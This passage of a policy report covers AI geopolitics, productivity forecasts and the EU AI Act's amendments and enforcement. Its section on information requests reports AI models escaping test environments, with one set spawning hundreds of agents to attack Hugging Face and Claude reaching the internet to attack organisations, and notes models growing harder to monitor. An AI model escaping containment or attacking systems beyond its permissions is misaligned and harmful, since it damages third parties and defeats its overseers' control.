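On the American side, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported plans for a US-Kazakhstan economic security zone. The State Department also listed Kazakhstan as a priority country in a later version of its $50 million funding notice, *Pax Silica AI Assistance Project*. Kazakhstan has uranium and other minerals to sell, and Pax Silica's members want suppliers other than China.

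On the Chinese side, the Kazakh government took public comments on the draft agreement until 15 July, the day before it signed. According to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, its stated reasons for joining were access to a forum for sharing good practice, stronger AI capabilities at home and a smaller technology gap. None of these concerned loss of control or dangerous models.

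The two memberships do not formally conflict, since the Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding and WAICO's published aims do not forbid ties with Washington. They could conflict in practice if, for example, Kazakhstan built a data centre with American chips and rented it to Chinese companies, because the export rules that Washington tightened in November could apply. Kazakhstan was not among the ten signatories in San Francisco the day before Washington tightened those rules, and staying out may suit it.

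Other countries are hedging in a similar way. Indonesia and Vietnam both signed the WAICO agreement and are on the State Department's list of priority countries. Neither had joined Pax Silica by the June summit, when its only Southeast Asian members were Singapore and the Philippines, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026).

### Why access comes first

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue in July. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

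Seeking a data centre rather than a treaty makes sense for a single government. Kazakhstan would benefit from a treaty that made frontier models safer whether or not it had pushed for one, but if it doesn't push for a data centre, the data centre goes to Uzbekistan. Washington can agree to a data centre cheaply, often with a private company's money. A cap on training would hurt leading American firms, and Washington is unlikely to accept one in exchange for any amount of Kazakh uranium. Rivalry between the United States and China also improves the terms for buyers that keep talking to both, and a joint Chinese-American regime might end that competition.

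The weakness of this strategy is that access to AI brings little influence over it. The UN's scientific panel concluded that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to shape the technology as well as from unequal access to it. Even a country that used imported chatbots widely would have had to wait for xAI to fix Grok.

This reasoning also fits some middle powers less well than it fits Kazakhstan. The Netherlands has the chip equipment maker ASML, and Taiwan has the chip manufacturer TSMC. Both places are hard to replace, so their governments had the leverage to ask for something on frontier models, such as notice before being cut off or a role in testing. Instead the Dutch signed the same declaration as everyone else. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power. Fear of losing American models and protection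 was probably also a factor.

### Could common standards link the two groups?

The split is likely to harden. If the San Francisco working groups turn their "shared endeavor" into common export rules, members will have to control what they share with China, and belonging to both groups will become harder. Beijing has already objected to the declaration. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes global governance as a choice between two "divergent paths", an open and inclusive Chinese one and an American one centred on export controls. G7 governments, which have sanctions on Russia and Iran, would also find it awkward to join them in WAICO, a Shanghai-based organisation, especially after Iran used the first summit to blame American and Israeli military AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school.

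Technical standards are the most plausible area for cooperation between the rival alliances, because engineers from rival countries already write them together. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that keeps the world's phone networks compatible, has American and Chinese members and is working on benchmarks for AI models. At its Geneva summit in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to share their methods for evaluating models. The network of AI institutes, which includes the United States, is also trying to agree on test methods, and work on standards is one of WAICO's main functions.

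If the two sides agreed on how to count the computing operations in a training run and how to test hacking ability, an American official could understand a Chinese test result, which is impossible if each country uses its own tasks and scoring. Shared methods would help the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. They would not settle what score makes a model too dangerous to release, which is a political decision that neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has made part of its work.

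Even the technical part is difficult. Washington classifies its tests of AI models' cyberattack ability and is very unlikely to share them with Beijing. Standards are also a way to win markets, since a company whose methods become the norm has less to change than its competitors. The platform planned for Panama is itself a standard, meant to separate trusted suppliers from the rest.

That platform might still be useful for arms control. Any limit on training would require knowing where the chips are, and a customs system that records the origin and movement of AI hardware across two dozen economies would be a start. But shippers would use it to get through customs faster, so smugglers would stay out of it, and it would not cover chips made and used inside China.

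## How did the pursuit of growth and productivity come to outrank restraint?

Countries joined Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization for chips, models and investment, and most other governments want the same things. Growth is slow and populations are ageing, so economies need more output from each worker, which AI might provide. AI companies can choose where to invest, so a government that regulates them strictly may lose investment to a neighbour. Each government therefore avoids strict regulation, even if it would prefer stricter rules everywhere.

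### Slow growth and mobile investment

American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year after that, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The G7 average was only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD figure quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). Output per hour doubles in about 30 years at 2.3% growth and in about 116 years at 0.6%.

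Ageing makes this worse. An economy's growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in output per hour. If hours fall by 0.4% a year because more people retire than start work, and output per hour rises by 0.6%, total output grows by only 0.2% a year, while pension and health care costs keep rising. If AI added half a percentage point to productivity growth, that country's total growth would more than triple, to 0.7%.

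Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects cloud companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend around $800 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments have responded to the prospect of such spending. Britain's new government promised to regulate AI, then concentrated on attracting American investment. France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully pressed for weaker requirements on the most general models in the EU's AI Act.

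The fear of losing investment is a reason not to regulate alone, but it is also a reason to regulate together, since under a common rule companies would have no looser jurisdiction to move to. The fear applies to some rules much more than others. The AI Act covers companies that sell in Europe wherever they train their models, so a company could escape it only by giving up its European customers, not by moving a data centre to the Gulf. Moving is most useful for avoiding rules on training itself, which only the state where the training takes place can easily enforce.

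### What economists forecast

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made one of the lowest estimates. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is what an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain for the whole economy equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected 5% of tasks by value and made them 13% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.05 × 0.13, or 0.65%. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn, while many others depend on context and have no clear right answer.

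The method measures savings on existing tasks, so it would miss much of the gain if AI sped up scientific research. Federal Reserve economists think that speedup has already begun.

The much higher estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year comes from a June 2025 paper by economists at the OECD, who were not speaking for the organisation. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, explain that they multiplied three numbers for each industry:

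1. The gain for a worker who uses AI, which they set at 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental results.
2. The share of tasks that AI can speed up considerably, which runs from 50% to 80% in finance, software and professional services, and from about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.
3. The share of firms that will use AI in their core business. By 2034 they expect 30% to 60% in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany.

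If 40% of an economy's tasks were exposed and 40% of firms used AI for them, the gain would be 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 4.8% over ten years.

In the scenario at the low end of the range, AI spreads as slowly as electricity did and can do only what it could in 2023. In the high-end scenario, it spreads as fast as mobile phones did, with better software built around the 2023 models. The range applies to the United States and Britain. Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the service industries that AI helps most, would gain 0.2 to 0.8 points.

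The OECD economists' headline figure is for labour productivity, which also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker, so it is not directly comparable with Acemoglu's. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025) estimates the American gain in total factor productivity at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year. That is roughly five to ten times Acemoglu's figure, which works out at about 0.07 points a year. Both estimates use the same basic method, so the gap must come mostly from their inputs.

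Other forecasters also expect modest gains. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth in the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 expected American output and productivity to stay close to their historical trends until 2030, even though they thought AI would improve greatly. These forecasts may prove too low, since AI has improved very quickly in 2026, but how fast firms adopt it will matter at least as much.

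Some official forecasts already include expected gains from AI. The Bank of Canada (2026) raised its estimate of growth in global potential output by around 0.2 percentage points a year for 2026 to 2028, and named AI as the largest reason. Compared with a forecast that assumes these gains, anything that slows AI looks like a loss.

### What anyone has measured

So far, the clearest economic effect of AI has come more from building data centres than from using the AI that runs in them. Using the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that by the third quarter of 2026 the data centre boom had made American GDP about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.6% higher including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. These figures are for the level of GDP, not its yearly growth,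 and they leave out any gain in productivity. Furman thinks there are early signs of such a gain, but calls them "debatable and not large".

Furman's estimate of the effect is small because he assumes that imports, which do not add to GDP, make up 75% of the extra spending. The import share is close to 90% for computers and only about 10% for construction. Capital Economics estimates a larger effect, about 0.3 percentage points of growth in both 2025 and 2026, which would add up to about twice Furman's estimate for investment alone.

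The import share also matters to countries competing for data centres. A country that makes no chips would import nearly all the equipment, so a $10 billion data centre might add only a few billion dollars to the country's output during construction. The larger gains would come from firms using AI, which they can often do through a data centre abroad.

Evidence on productivity itself is thinner. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI had so far had only a small effect on overall productivity growth, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. A Stanford economist quoted by Ma (2026) in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* thinks the gains have started to arrive. On this view, productivity follows a J-curve, in which firms first spend heavily on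 reorganising their work and see the benefit later. Both sides agree that productivity growth has risen, but a few years of national data cannot settle their disagreement about the cause.

The results for individual firms are mixed. A study of EU and American firms from 2019 to 2024, included in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on companies' use of AI, found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with the gains concentrated in large firms. But *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no consistent link between deeper use of AI and revenue per employee at America's largest listed companies.

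| Source | What it counts | Size | Period | Measured or forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The simple macroeconomics of AI* | Total factor productivity | At most 0.66% in all | Ten years | Forecast |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Labour productivity, US and UK | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Ten years | Forecast |
| Furman | US GDP, through spending and share prices | About 0.6% higher | Mid-2024 to autumn 2026 | Model simulation of past spending |
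| *From the firm- to the application-level* | Labour productivity of EU and US firms using AI | About 4% | 2019 to 2024 | Estimated from firms' data |
| Carollo and colleagues | Overall US productivity growth | Small | To mid-2026 | Judgment from existing data |

Governments are therefore protecting both a forecast gain in productivity and a boom already under way. The boom may matter more to the American government. Furman estimates that an end to the boom would take about half a percentage point off growth in the following year and a quarter of a point the year after. "Our economy is leveraged on this idea that AI will make us rich," the economist Allison Schrager told CBS News.

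### Do AI rules cost growth?

Small companies make the most specific complaints. ACT | The App Association, a trade body, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms and blames a "regulate first, innovate later" approach for holding back AI in Europe. According to TechRound's *Experts Comment*, 58% of the EU and British developers surveyed reported launch delays because of regulation, with average annual losses of €94,000 to €322,000 per firm. This evidence is weak because the association has an interest in the result and the firms reported their own losses. The 58% figure also includes British developers, although Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act.

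Regulation does burden some small firms. TechRound points out that a three-person company making software to screen job applicants has the same duties under the AI Act as a 10,000-person firm making the same product, and that assessing such a system can cost six figures. Most frontier developers are very large, so this example has little bearing on rules for them.

Independent studies have found little damage from regulation, but they don't yet provide much evidence about the AI Act. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) used data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 to explain why the EU spends a smaller share of its income on research than the United States. Strict regulation accounted for about 2% of the gap, a result that was not statistically significant. Fragmented capital markets, a smaller high-tech sector and lower public research spending explained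 most of the difference. The paper's measure of regulation covers product markets in general, not AI.

They also found that European patent applications in core AI technology rose by 98% after the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, against 79% in the United States. The comparison includes only one year of data after the proposal, when the Act did not yet bind anyone and the EU was also subsidising the industry. A proposal can discourage investors before it becomes law, so the comparison is informative, but it cannot measure the cost of compliance.

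Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, found no sustained change in approvals or patents for medical AI devices after the Act was announced. The exception in their data was investment in start-ups, which differed between EU and non-EU countries. Meta and Apple have complained about EU regulation in connection with releasing AI products there. Delays in releasing products can leave users worse off, but Tomić and Dragičević note that the case against EU rules rests largely on such individual examples.

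Supporters of regulation reply that trust and legal certainty help firms adopt AI. A hospital may be readier to buy a system if it knows what tests the system has passed and who is liable when it fails. For *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas held 15 interviews and a workshop with another 15 people from companies and civil society groups. Participants raised, among other things, the value of a trustworthy standard and of one EU-wide rule instead of separate national ones. Even Kratsios made a similar point at Delhi. The argument is plausible, but evidence from 30 people cannot show that rules raise adoption overall. Some rules would not help, because rules that change often or arrive late create the uncertainty that firms complain about.

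The OECD economists' range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year from AI gives a rough idea of what rules on frontier models could cost. At those rates, a rule that delayed every use of AI by six months would leave output per hour 0.2% to 0.65% lower than otherwise. A 30-day review before release, the period in Executive Order 14409, would lower it by about 0.03% to 0.1%, even if the whole gain depended on the newest models. A loss at the top of this second range would cost the United States more than $30 billion a year, though a serious cyberattack could also cost billions.

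A limit on training would cost more, because it would stop improvements instead of delaying them. But even the OECD economists' highest estimate assumes only 2023 models with better software around them, so most of that gain could still arrive if nobody trained a more capable model. The growth forecasts that governments cite therefore support helping firms adopt AI more than they support letting developers train whatever they like. The economic damage from a limit would come sooner, through lower data centre spending and share prices.

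### Governments' priorities and the public's

In the consultation before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first; most others put safety first. The OECD's reply (2026) shows that respondents could choose up to four themes, from a list that also included human rights, human oversight and open-source software. A government could therefore choose both capacity-building and safety, so the ranking does not show that governments dismissed safety. Respondents also volunteered, so they were not a representative sample.

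The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, published by the UN, has a similar emphasis. Its first point of emerging agreement is that AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks. The second is about gaps in computing power, skills and institutions.

The American public is much more worried. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found in October that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

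Opinion on AI varies by region, so these polls do not show that governments everywhere are ignoring their voters. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A government in Jakarta that asks for data centres may be closer to public opinion than the one in Washington is. Voters who worry about how fast AI is moving may also not support a particular law, or may care more about prices or health care.

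Opposition has had more effect where the burdens of AI are local and visible. Economists and investors told CBS News that the Democrats' victories in November would probably make data centres slower and more expensive to build, because many voters don't want them. Proposals range from mild conditions to a moratorium on construction. Those fights could slow frontier AI without producing any rule on how safe a model has to be.

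### Company spending and regulators' budgets

Any government that wanted to restrain AI companies would have far less money than the companies do. Wilkinson and colleagues put the EU's budget for implementing and enforcing the AI Act at €1 billion, though they give no source for the figure. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute when it announced the institute in 2023. The big cloud companies spend $800 billion a year, or about $90 million an hour, so they spend the equivalent of the institute's two-year budget in less than two hours.

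The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a regulator does not have to build data centres. It needs engineers, some computing power and the legal right to inspect companies. Wilkinson and colleagues report that agencies cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry, and more money would help them do so. A parliament can grant the right to inspect at little expense if it is willing to face the companies' objections.

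The companies also spend money to influence the rules. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a calculation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels rose by more than 50% in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. That covers all digital policy, so the amount spent on AI alone must be smaller. The whole budget equals about two hours of the cloud companies' investment spending.

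Lobbying probably works partly because governments already share the industry's worries about growth. France and Germany made the argument about competitiveness themselves. Companies and their associations can also pay for surveys of the burdens of regulation, such as the one on launch delays, while regulators have little money to study the harm from weak regulation. Ministers weighing the two may therefore have figures only for the burdens.

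## How far has Europe retreated from regulating AI, and what still binds?

Most governments that hope for growth from AI have avoided strict rules, but the European Union had already adopted some. Its AI Act is the only law in force that places binding duties on frontier developers across 27 countries. In July 2026 the EU postponed and narrowed parts of the Act but left the duties for the most capable models almost unchanged. On 2 August the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties.

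### How the AI Act works

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. For most AI, the duties depend on what people use a system for, and the Act has four tiers:

- Prohibited practices include scoring citizens on their social behaviour and manipulating people in ways that harm them. These bans have applied since February 2025.
- High-risk systems are of two kinds. Some help to make decisions about people, for instance in hiring, lending, schools and policing, and others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess the system before selling it.
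- Some systems have only transparency duties. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes have had to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
- The Act adds almost nothing for everything else, such as spam filters.

A general-purpose model does not fit into one tier, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The Act therefore has separate duties for the companies that develop such models. All of them must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious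 incidents and protect them against theft.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the American Congress, is ten times higher.

Under Article 2 of the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based.

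### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
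| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | AI Act duties apply directly | Similar duties to follow under machinery law by August 2028 |
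| Sexual images of real people made without consent | No specific ban on the AI systems | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties since August 2025 | Duties unchanged |

The postponement will have effects after 2027 because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type. A company could start selling software that ranks job applicants in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. Frequent updates will probably end many of these exemptions, although the rule gives companies a reason to keep updates small. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

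The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk tier. An AI component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that companies can drop the matching AI Act duties. Firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized get simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines.

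The final law is firmer than the proposal in one respect. The proposal tied the new dates for the high-risk duties to the readiness of technical standards (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, May 2026). The final text has fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

#### The ban on "nudification" apps

In January the Commission used the Digital Services Act to investigate X over Grok's sexualised images. From 2 December, the Omnibus bans anyone from selling or using an AI system in the EU to make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to make child sexual abuse material.

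The ban covers apps designed for the purpose, as well as any general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The second category would include Grok as it worked in January. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

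The EU agreed on this ban within about six months of the scandal, in the same law that delayed the high-risk duties. X had promised to block such images only where they were illegal, and they are now illegal in considerably more places.

#### New powers for the AI Office

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, now has sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. It also supervises AI inside very large platforms, such as Grok on X. Its officials can search and seal offices, order companies to give them access to a system, and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to comply. But they can enter only premises inside the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their research elsewhere.

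### What still binds frontier developers

The Act states its duties for frontier models in general terms, such as the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail, including which risks to examine and how often. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

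Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory, and signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list includes neither Meta nor any Chinese developer. Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more demands for information. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through binding legal acts, so Meta can continue to prove its compliance in its own way.

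The AI Office can take three steps, which Christoph describes in order:

1. It can demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model.
2. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

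The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The European Commission plans to use these powers sparingly. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* names informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first choice and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Talking first is sensible while both sides are still working out what a good risk assessment contains. But companies will put more effort into these dialogues if they expect the Commission to go further when the talks fail.

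The office also has few people for the job. In the spring it had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Omnibus requires the office to have adequate resources but provides no money, and gives it more systems to supervise.

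### Information requests and the summer incidents

The Commission first used its powers about three weeks after receiving them, when it sent formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

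Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined the informal talks.

By then the Commission had a harder case to consider. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Two models had created more than 700 agents that attacked the site together, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

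The EU had to rely on the companies for much of what it knew. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that Europe had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But she told ECO that the Commission had heard of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

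OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the office sent both companies a second round of requests, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. The *EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

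In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced any fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

#### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

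The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the Act therefore does not cover the summer incidents. If they are right, it has much the same gap as the Council of Europe's treaty for models still in the laboratory.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials of a product, so it seems a strain for the Commission to apply it to an unplanned escape onto Hugging Face's servers. People familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a better argument, that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment. Both companies already sell models in Europe and must assess the risks of those models, so the Commission could treat an escape as evidence of poor assessment. It would still have to connect the escape to a model on sale.

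Companies also use their newest models internally before selling them, and it is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers this use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the testing organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of Article 2 under which it would. The memorandum also examines objections based on the research exemption and on the wording about placing a model on the market. Formal proceedings could lead to a court ruling on the question, which would be more useful to future regulators than a modest fine.

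In an open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk, signatories including Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Of the four tests for effective governance, the Act passes two, because it is binding and, on paper, carries consequences. It passes the coverage test only for models that companies offer in Europe, and verification remains weak until the AI Office evaluates a model itself.

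### Why the EU gave way

In a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed much of the gap with the United States on Europe's weakness in technology. He counted about 100 EU laws aimed at the technology sector and more than 270 regulators. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Draghi called for a pause in its high-risk rules a year after his report. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that companies were also attacking EU digital rules in general as too burdensome.

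Technical standards were late as well. The Act requires high-risk systems to use good-quality data, and a standard sets out the checks that prove this. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. Without standards, each company would have had to design its own checks and hope that regulators accepted them. Member states also had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be its contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高. The EU's own members therefore caused part of the burden that it cited as a reason for delay.

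The Commission initially resisted the delay it later proposed. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported that Virkkunen opposed postponing the Act and insisted that the standards and national authorities had to be ready.

The United States also applied pressure, but it was probably not decisive. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. Yet the EU kept its rules for frontier models, which mostly cover American companies, and postponed rules that weigh on many European firms. This suggests that complaints from European industry and missing standards mattered more. Frontier developers, by contrast, already had guidance, because the code of practice had appeared in July 2025.

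The delay in writing standards explains the new dates, but not the weaker duty on staff knowledge or the narrower definition of a safety component. Those last two changes permanently reduce obligations. American pressure may also affect enforcement more than it affected the legal text. Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings could raise tensions with Washington, and the Commission can choose when to open them.

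### Simplification or deregulation?

The Commission describes the Omnibus as simplification, not deregulation. The law's introduction says it eases compliance "without reducing the level of protection" that the AI Act is meant to provide. Supporters can point out that the main high-risk requirements survive, the new dates are fixed, and the AI Office has more power than before.

In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's wider digital package, which also covered data protection, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. That criticism applies more to the high-risk rules than to the frontier rules. A person who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty AI system in early 2027 will have less protection than the original timetable promised, because the high-risk rules now apply only from December of that year. The exemption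 for systems already on sale will prolong this gap.

The EU had good reasons not to enforce rules that companies had no agreed way of following, but delaying and narrowing an adopted rule is still a regulatory retreat. Studies so far have found little evidence that regulation explains Europe's slow growth, which weakens the case for the permanent cuts more than the case for the delay.

Europe has retreated only slightly from regulating frontier AI. The duties apply, and the Commission has begun asking questions under them. The main risk now is that it will enforce them too cautiously.

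### Are other countries copying the EU?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. Companies sometimes apply one European standard everywhere because separate versions cost more, and governments sometimes copy the law, as many did with the EU's data protection rules.

Companies have a reason to follow the AI Act's frontier rules everywhere. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so a safety test it runs to comply with the Act also covers the model Americans use. The effect is much weaker for rules about what a system may produce, because a company can switch off an image feature country by country, as X promised to do with Grok.

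Governments have copied the structure of the Act more readily than its strictness. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it puts stricter duties on AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, requires labels on some AI-generated content, and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. It also sets safety duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea could tighten the law later, and the law was easier to pass because it demanded little.

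Vietnam passed a law with risk tiers in December 2025, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill a year earlier. Canada's AI bill, however, lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and has no penalties for companies. Colorado has replaced its law on high-risk systems, the American law most similar to the EU's, with a weaker one. The EU's delay of its own high-risk rules makes them harder to recommend as a model, since no country can yet see how they work in practice.

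The United Kingdom has moved furthest from its own promises. Labour won the 2024 election after pledging binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but its government had published no bill to introduce them by the end of 2025. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security and less on issues such as bias.

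The institute still does respected technical work, but a company can refuse it access without breaking any law. In the EU, refusing the AI Office access could lead to a fine, although the office has not yet announced an evaluation of any model.

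## Can Europe build enough AI of its own to catch up?

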